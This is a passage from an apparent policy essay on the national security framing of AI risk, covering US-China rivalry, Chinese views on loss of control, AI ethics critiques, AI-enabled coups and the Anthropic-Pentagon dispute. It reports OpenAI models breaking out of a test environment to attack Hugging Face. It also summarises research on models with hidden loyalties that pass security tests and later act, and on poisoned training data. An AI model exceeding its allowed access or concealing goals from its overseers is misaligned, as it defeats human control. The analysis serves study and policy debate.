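Defenders of the security frame can reply that the rivalry began before safety advocates invoked it and has other causes. Some of the pressure came from the technology industry. According to Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote an essay against regulation that called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. China also has its own motives. *Accurately Grasping the Frontier of AI Development and the Competitive Landscape* (Yu, 2026), published in *Qiushi* in May 2026, relayed Xi Jinping's view that developing AI faster is a strategic question for the country. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks it is already too late to avoid a race. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers,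 with little sign of an arms control agreement.

This is a good answer to anyone who blames advocates for the whole race, but it doesn't show that their words are harmless. In the two-team example, complete safety is only just possible at an enmity of 0.5, and at 0.6 the chance of disaster is 17 percent. A small increase in enmity matters more if the rivalry is already close to a dangerous point than it would between friendly countries.

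Some security measures may also slow a race without provoking one. Chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle but would place little burden on Chinese companies that had bought them legally. They would not threaten China the way an American Manhattan Project or a plan to sabotage data centres would.

Location checks are still somewhat provocative, because their immediate purpose is to enforce the export controls that Qing blames for the loss of trust. In the racing model, which is only a rough guide here, using chip controls to remove one of three competitors would improve safety only if the controls raised the enmity between the remaining two by less than half. A measure that quietly enforces existing limits could easily meet that condition, but one that a politician announces as a blow against China might not.

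Another reply is that losing control of AI would threaten both the United States and China, so warning about it should give them a reason to cooperate. AE Studio made a version of this argument to Republicans, but it prevents a race only if China's leaders also believe it.

### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese official publications now describe loss of control in much the same terms as AI safety advocates in San Francisco. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). The article opened by saying that something humanity had long worried about had finally happened. It explained the paperclip thought experiment that had embarrassed one of the Gladstone report's authors. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent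 chance that AI escapes control completely, noted that the AI scientist Yann LeCun finds such fears exaggerated, and sided with those who think the risk is real.

Zhong then blamed the United States, arguing that American policy leaves AI development to the market and pays little attention to safety, and that the break-in was an example of the result. Jack Clark had made a similar argument about China to Congress a year earlier. Each country can accept that loss of control is dangerous and conclude that the other is the one likely to cause it. That belief gives each a reason to demand restraint from its rival, but also to try to get ahead of it.

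Zhong firmly rejected giving up AI development, and Chinese officials took a similar line in September. In a statement that Clark reproduced, researchers and founders from the leading American laboratories had asked their government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Chinese readers also learned from the Global Times that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, in a report that Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. But Beijing dismissed the request for a slowdown, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

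That same weekend Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime's security. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, judges that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, similarly considers China's race for AI inseparable from the Party's need to stay in control. An American advocate and a Chinese minister might agree that AI must remain "controllable" while the advocate is thinking of a system that resists shutdown and the minister of a chatbot that criticises the Party.

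The overlap is still considerable. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried Anthropic's researchers. The Chinese government also has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls, because it wants no rival to its authority.

Qing's essay on 16 November went further than the earlier statements. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could handle such dangers alone. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which suggests the wording was deliberate. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026),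 jacquesthibs, a writer on the forum LessWrong, cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

This is the best evidence yet that Beijing could see loss of control as a shared threat. Qing's proposed response is much more modest. The essay calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but not for slowing down. It advises countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Frontier models would presumably come later, although they are the reason for the alarm. The essay also asks countries to oppose stretching "national security" to cover AI in general, so an American who raises loss of control as a security matter is using the framing it objects to.

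Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Meanwhile, Chinese developers are talking openly about building AI that improves itself, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

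## Harms and allies the frame leaves out

Like accidental loss of control, many of AI's everyday harms have no enemy behind them, and the national security frame tends to leave them out. In a letter about the renamed British institute (UK Parliament, 2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks it would focus on. The Center for AI Policy noted that each of these has "a clear perpetrator". Fraud and child abuse don't threaten the state, but the police can at least look for the people responsible.

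### What makes a harm look like a security threat

A harm is easier to present as a security threat if it has an identifiable enemy, if the damage is sudden and visible, and if security agencies control a remedy. Bioterrorism does well on all of these. A terrorist who releases a virus is plainly an enemy, people start dying within weeks, and the government has spies to look for the attacker and medical stockpiles to limit the damage. Most of the harms that AI might cause look very different:

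| Harm | Identifiable enemy | Sudden, visible damage | Remedy that security agencies control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring | No, since the employer may not know about it | No | No, mainly employment law |
| Job loss | No | Sometimes, if a large employer closes an office | No, mainly taxes, benefits and training |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | A company, but hardly an enemy | Rarely, because it is gradual and private | No, mainly product and consumer law |
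| Slow loss of human influence | No | No | No, and the agencies may add to it |
| Accidental misalignment | No, unless the AI itself counts | Not until something goes wrong | Few, since the developer controls the training |

Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and marks down people with career gaps, most of whom are women. A rejected applicant learns only that somebody else got the job. The pattern appears when someone compares thousands of decisions, and courts, unlike the military, can do something about it.

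Politicians sometimes treat economic and social harms as security threats if they can blame a foreigner. Trump put tariffs on imported steel in 2018 under a national security law, partly to protect American steelworkers. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because of what Beijing might do with it, not because of the hours teenagers spent on it. But politicians have no foreigner to blame when an American company replaces its clerks with an American chatbot, or when a lonely teenager becomes attached to one, which can happen just as easily as with a Chinese chatbot.

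Slow loss of human influence is harder still to present as a national security threat. Companies and ministries might hand one decision after another to AI because it is faster and cheaper, until people can no longer regain control of them. No single step would look like an attack. Armed forces that automate decisions to keep up with a rival would contribute to this loss.

Accidental misalignment fits the national security frame almost as badly. A system can learn the wrong goal in training even though everyone involved meant well, and nobody will see the fault while the system behaves well. The remedy depends mostly on how the developer trains, tests and contains the system. Advocates can cast the AI as the enemy, as RAND did in its Robot Insurgency war game, but governments usually fight an enemy after it has attacked, and a misaligned system needs fixing before then. The attack on Hugging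 Face in July 2026 did visible damage, but the attackers were models that an American company was deliberately testing.

Pandemics show that a problem can be treated as a national security threat without an enemy, but their damage is obvious and governments have some remedies ready. Misalignment also has no enemy, and until there has been an accident, it has neither obvious damage nor ready remedies.

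The frame also leaves out the harms that most easily worry the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. They wanted to mobilise voters, so the result matters less to an advocate who only needs to convince a few officials.

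### Does catastrophe crowd out everything else?

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

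Each person read either five news headlines with short introductions or none. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's were about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the last study asked every participant about all of these.

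The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third may be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

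One contrary result, from the May study, was probably due to chance. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger June study tested for the same effect and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

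This is good evidence against the simple version of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make people care less about bias. But participants read a handful of headlines once, which is quite different from following the news for three years. The headlines were also about extinction in general. A headline about a Chinese superweapon might affect readers differently, because they would have someone to be angry with.

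The experiments provide even less evidence about agencies. A person in a survey can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, since caring about one doesn't require caring less about the other. But a testing office has a fixed number of staff, and anyone it moves to hacking tests is no longer checking for bias. Officials also specialise, so an office that hires virologists and former spies for five years will be good at finding the problems those hires know about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

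Evidence of crowding out at the British institute, the most obvious place to look for it, is mixed. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a "fairness innovation challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Fortune (2025) asked the government who might now monitor bias in AI and had received no answer by publication. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told the magazine that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority.

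But Kyle also said that the new name reflected what the institute had always concentrated on. If so, little money may have moved. Fear of catastrophe had helped create the institute, so without that fear there might have been no testers at all. The question is harder to answer in the United States, because many Republicans had their own reasons for wanting to stop government work on bias. Budgets and staff lists from before and after the change would settle more of this than another public survey.

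### "Safety revisionism"

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and campaigners concerned chiefly with present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and military use. They complain that talk of catastrophe and of a race with China distracts from these harms and, more seriously, that it helps bring unreliable AI into the armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this case in most detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI.

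They start from an older kind of safety, which engineers developed for nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found it by asking how much risk a society will tolerate. For nuclear power he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and the public should decide through its institutions whether to accept it. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.

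Once a society has set a limit, engineers have to show that a system stays within it. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Many industries express the target as a safety integrity level. At the loosest level, a protective system may fail up to one in ten times that it is needed, and at the strictest, no more than one in 10,000.

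Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers and "AI safety" organisations have kept the vocabulary of this discipline and dropped its substance, which they call "safety revisionism". They give several examples:

- "Safety" used to mean that a system doesn't harm people or its surroundings in a particular use. In AI it has come to mean that a model follows human intentions, or that dangerous capabilities don't spread.
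- A safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets a limit somebody else has set. They accuse Google DeepMind's safety framework of using safety cases to set the target as well.
- Developers promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how small the chance must be.
- "Red-teaming" in computer security is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

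They contrast general tests of AI models with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify a military target.

If falling behind in the race with China is the worst thing that can happen, an army has a reason to field a system before anybody has shown that it works. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. The task force tested broad capabilities instead of using established military methods, and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The US Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had advised against using commercial models in operations.

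Their gravest evidence is from Gaza. They cite press investigations reporting that the Israeli army used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were known to be poor at Arabic, and passed the results to other systems that recommended targets. One program estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

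*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a 2026 report by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, examines how such errors add up. In the AI Now Institute's account of the report, Khlaaf describes a series of flawed algorithms that feed into one another, with people at the end who tend to accept the result unchecked. To illustrate with invented numbers, if four programs in a row are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will be right only about 66 percent of the time, which would fall far short of even the loosest safety integrity level.

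The objection is itself partly a national security argument. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that an enemy could plant corrupted material in the public data that commercial models learn from, and so reach the military systems built on those models. They conclude that rushing may be what puts the United States at a disadvantage against China. A hawk could agree with all of this and ask for stricter military testing.

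### Where safety advocates disagree

Most of the evidence concerns companies and armies. Safety nonprofits didn't choose targets in Gaza or run Task Force Lima, and many want reliable systems as much as Khlaaf does. Two months before the paper, the Center for AI Policy wrote that even amid geopolitical competition there was "no value in having AI systems that are unreliable and dangerous", and mentioned battlefield malfunctions. The charge applies more fairly to advocates who courted the Pentagon, such as Beall, who asked for a more lethal military.

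Advocates also reject the word "speculative". When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many advocates saw the accident they had been predicting. In press comments collected by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf blamed "a task with poor parameters" and a test environment that still had an outside connection, and called the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem. The two accounts are easier to combine than either side suggests. Bad instructions and poor containment are ordinary engineering faults, and they are also a likely way for a capable system to get out of control. But the engineering account underrates the fact that the models found an unknown flaw and used it to attack another company, which a badly specified program of the older kind could not have done.

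Khlaaf has been sceptical about AI capabilities too. She called the Mythos announcement "a marketing post" and complained that Anthropic had given no false alarm rate and no comparison with existing security tools. Those were reasonable things to ask of a company describing its own product. But the events of July make it hard to dismiss AI hacking as marketing, and they weaken the 2025 paper's claim that AI is a support tool and not a weapon.

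The two sides also disagree about method. Traditional engineers want a defined use and, where possible, a record of failures. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and there is no record of the event advocates fear most, so they test what a model is capable of doing. Khlaaf's side can answer that a test not tied to a particular use can't show that anything is safe. That is true, and careful advocates accept it. The same reasoning applies to some of Khlaaf's own evidence. In a 2026 statement on military AI, she says that generative models make things up "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", but a general figure can't show how well a particular model does on a particular military task.

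The critics have the better case on who should set the limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* borrows its limit from Compton, a physicist working in secret, and no legislature ever voted on it. His example also suggests that the nuclear age was less democratic about risk than Khlaaf and Myers West make it sound. They admit that agreeing on such limits can take decades, which will seem far too long to someone who expects superintelligence in a few years. Armies could meanwhile apply the standards they already have, though.

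Some safety researchers have tried to borrow from the older discipline. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation. Developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, report incidents to a government agency, and let the agency help change their safety procedures. This answers the complaint that companies judge themselves. But it also renames the safety case again, and a developer could easily write a case about national security without addressing whether the model discriminates.

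### A divided field

The AI safety and AI ethics communities had drifted apart before most safety advocates took up the security frame. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps. When they excluded the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90 percent.

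The separation is only partial. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, although the sorting relied on keywords, and people can share vocabulary without sharing aims. Roytburg and Miller trace the split partly to mutual complaints. Ethics researchers think safety work takes money and attention from people AI is hurting now, and safety researchers find calls for justice hard to turn into instructions for an engineer.

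The security frame adds a practical obstacle because it sends advocates to the institutions the other camp most distrusts. In June 2026 Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. 137 organisations backed it, including Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The best-known AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), ControlAI and Pause AI, are not on the list. They may not have been asked, and FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. But an advocate who needs the Pentagon's goodwill would have found the statement very hard to sign.

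Advocates stand to lose mostly political influence. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights alone represents more than 240 national organisations, many with members in every state and long relationships with Democrats in Congress. Unions can turn out voters. Engineers like Khlaaf can tell a defence committee, with more authority than most advocates, that a system isn't ready. The frame was meant for a Republican government, and advocates would want these allies under a Democratic one.

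The groups have still pursued the same goal when a proposal threatened them all. In June 2025 the Leadership Conference wrote to senators opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led group that works on both present and catastrophic harms, helped lead a separate appeal by more than 140 organisations. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Project Liberty, *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws*, 2025).

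They have also agreed on a positive programme, though not in security language. At a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, FLI brought together unions, churches, conservatives and progressives to finish a list of 33 principles. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, names supporters including Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists ControlAI and Pause AI alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the few groups that also signed the statement on warfare.

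Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers most of what the security frame leaves out. It calls for a ban on racing to superintelligence, but also for shared prosperity, protection from emotional manipulation, and AI that doesn't "enfeeble" its users. On Khlaaf's central point, it calls for independent oversight, "not industry self-regulation". It mentions national security once, in a list of things at risk. None of its 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, and the AI Now Institute did not sign it.

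## Security powers and the concentration of state power

Many people who object to military AI also distrust the agencies that the security frame would put in charge, and some safety advocates share this distrust. Power concentration means that a small group in a government or company uses AI to gain lasting control over others. An agency strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and reckless laboratories could also use AI to dominate its own country. Advocates' usual definition of catastrophic AI risk doesn't quite cover this outcome, because some humans, though very few, would still control the future.

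### How the checks weaken

Secrecy alone can weaken the checks on state power, even if nobody plans to seize it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AI, where accountability "flows outward" to regulators and the public, with AI built for the state, where it "flows upward". During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman came across the Manhattan Project while investigating military spending and agreed to leave it alone. He later spent almost three months as vice president but got a full briefing on the bomb only after Roosevelt died.

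Emergency powers let a president act before judges and legislators can object, though their later objections can succeed. When Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them about eight weeks later. That was fast for a court, but it is slow compared with AI development, where companies release new models every few months.

Security work also reduces the number of suppliers. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance for top secret projects. Careful vetting is sensible, but a newcomer may not survive the wait, and the few companies that pass come to depend on one customer, the government. Staff who think a classified project has gone wrong can't describe it to a journalist.

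A government that wanted to rule by force would still need thousands of people to cooperate. During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, hardliners sent troops to crush the resistance around the Russian parliament. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

### Coups that need no soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, ask what would happen if AI made that cooperation unnecessary. They are writing about systems more capable than people at most military and government work, and describe three ways in which such systems could help a small group, or even one person, take over a democracy:

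- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the people at the top.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who runs an AI project trains its models to serve that person while appearing to serve everybody. Military robots could pass their security tests and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives have sole use of AI that is far better than people at hacking, planning, persuasion and designing weapons, and they build up their power until nobody can stop them.

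A simple calculation, not taken from the report, shows why the first of these matters. If an illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12 percent. If obedient software replaces 18 of them, that chance rises to 81 percent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so both refusal and obedience can spread, but removing most of the people who might refuse still makes the order much less risky to give.

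Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to set and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit models for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The danger is still some way off, because an army would first have to hand most of its soldiers' work to machines. But it would be risky to postpone the problem. An army that automates gradually, through individually reasonable purchases, might notice only afterwards that nobody was left who could refuse an order. A race with China would encourage such purchases, and the national security framing gives officials a reason to make them quickly and in secret.

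### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a similar worry by accepting two main premises of the case for a national project such as Aschenbrenner's and following them further than its supporters do. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They derive three dangers from these premises, which a country would have to get past one after another to win the race.

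The first is war, because a rival that fears American domination may attack the project, which is the premise of MAIM. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk, and none helps the case for racing. If the rival hasn't grasped what superintelligence means, there is no race to win. The project could be kept secret, but it is probably too big to hide. And if the rival holds back because it expects to win, the race must be very close, which leaves no time for safety.

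The second risk is loss of control. AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. An advantage that large also implies very sudden progress, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Sudden progress leaves engineers little time to adapt their control methods to a much more capable system.

The third danger remains even if everything else goes well. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Aschenbrenner relies partly on soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman reply that the AI would need a comparable duty, with constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions,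 and that a hurried and secret project is poorly suited to working out those principles. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper in their own list of three dangers, which keeps war and loss of control but replaces this one with the chance of losing the race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that its rival holds back, a country can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9.

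The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 10 or more, holding back would never pay off. Much of the paper's case for a low number is that victory would endanger democracy at home. But the people making the decision might end up with the power themselves, and they may not count that as a loss. The argument is therefore more persuasive to Congress and the public than to a president or a project's director.

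The argument also applies only to people who accept its premises. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually and wants America to keep a general lead in technology can reject the idea of a decisive advantage, and with it most of the paper's conclusions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested who may set limits on the government's use of AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how it began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis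 of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop uses that broke these terms.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, American agencies can legally buy some kinds of personal data, and AI could assemble scattered records into a file on almost anybody.

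According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should set the limits. The department wanted the law to be the only limit, while Anthropic wanted a promise that would still apply if the law allowed more than the company thought safe.

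On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

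### The powers used and what the courts decided

On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "effective altruism" and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Seven months after Hegseth's statement, his department campaigned publicly against effective altruism.

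| Power | Normal purpose | Use against Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Directing industry for national defence | Hegseth threatened to compel supply without limits | Threat not carried out |
| Presidential directive | Managing federal agencies | Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked in August |
| Defence supply chain law that began in 2010 | Keeping saboteurs out of sensitive military systems | Hegseth excluded Claude and also announced a wider boycott by contractors | Blocked in August |
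| Federal supply chain law of 2018 | Keeping risky technology out of government purchases | Hegseth barred Claude from the military and its contractors' work for it | Upheld in September |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The older supply chain law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, had written in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved during an operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

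The government's conduct also weakened its case. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Judge Lin wrote that an empty appeal to national security was "not a blank check". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the department remained free to buy AI from another company. Lin objected to the penalties the department had added.

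The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (Washington Examiner) quotes the court weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. The majority held that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It wrote that the president and the defense secretary should balance the risks.

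The two decisions concern different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the judges differed on how closely to examine a claim of national security. Lin compared what officials said with what they did. The appeals court gave much more weight to officials' judgement, as courts usually do when the government claims military necessity. That deference is one reason advocates should be careful about handing AI to institutions that can make such claims.

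Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in late November, and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

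### What its security record was worth

Few AI companies had done more than Anthropic to present AI as a national security matter. Amodei had called on democracies to use it for "robust military superiority", and Jack Clark had asked Congress for faster adoption by the intelligence agencies. This did not protect the company when it refused a request. It may have made refusal riskier, because when a supplier calls its product vital to national defence, the government can more easily argue that no private company should be able to withhold it.

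The security frame doesn't explain the whole dispute, though. The supply chain laws already existed, and hostility to Anthropic played a large part. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A more compliant company with the same record would probably have kept its contract. But this shows that competition between suppliers helps little if the customer can switch to whichever asks for the fewest limits.

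Anthropic's importance to national security also gave it much more room to recover than a supplier the government didn't need would have had. In April, less than two months after Trump's order, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei, and the NSA had reportedly begun using the model. In September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed the White House accord alongside Trump.

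The dispute also brought Anthropic allies that security framing tends to lose. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The docket shows one brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Many of the company's supporters were defending free speech and limits on executive power rather than AI safety, so they may not support it in the next dispute. Still, a dispute about restraining the Pentagon attracted a far broader coalition than earlier requests to give it more authority.

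### The case for state control

Hegseth's position deserves more consideration than his language might suggest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials wanting an exception to its limits would have to phone the company for permission, and a general in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object to that.

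Private power over AI is concentrated too. A handful of companies build the leading models, and most of their executives answer to shareholders and boards instead of voters. An executive who tightens a usage policy for good reasons can drop it a year later for bad ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to seizing power, two of which an executive could take, and only a state would have the courts and police to prevent it. Leaving dangerous AI in private hands is therefore also risky, and advocates who distrust the Pentagon still have to explain who will restrain the companies.

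But the state extends beyond the Defense Department. Congress can regulate companies and limit what the army does with their products, and courts can hear complaints against both. The case for public control is strong, and it doesn't require one secretary or one agency to have the final say. Anthropic's contract was a weak substitute for a law because it covered only one supplier, depended on that company's willingness to stand firm, and stopped mattering once the Pentagon bought elsewhere.

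### Roles for security agencies without sole command

Several designs would let security agencies use their expertise on AI without putting them in sole charge:

- **Limits written into law.** Congress could restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for every supplier at once. Officials would no longer face a different set of private terms for each model, which answers Thayer's complaint.
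- **Legislative oversight.** Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s after revelations of spying on Americans, and similar committees could follow classified AI projects. Notifying them isn't enough. Hegseth told Congress about the Anthropic designation, as the law required, but his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. A committee that can withhold money has a better chance of getting an answer.
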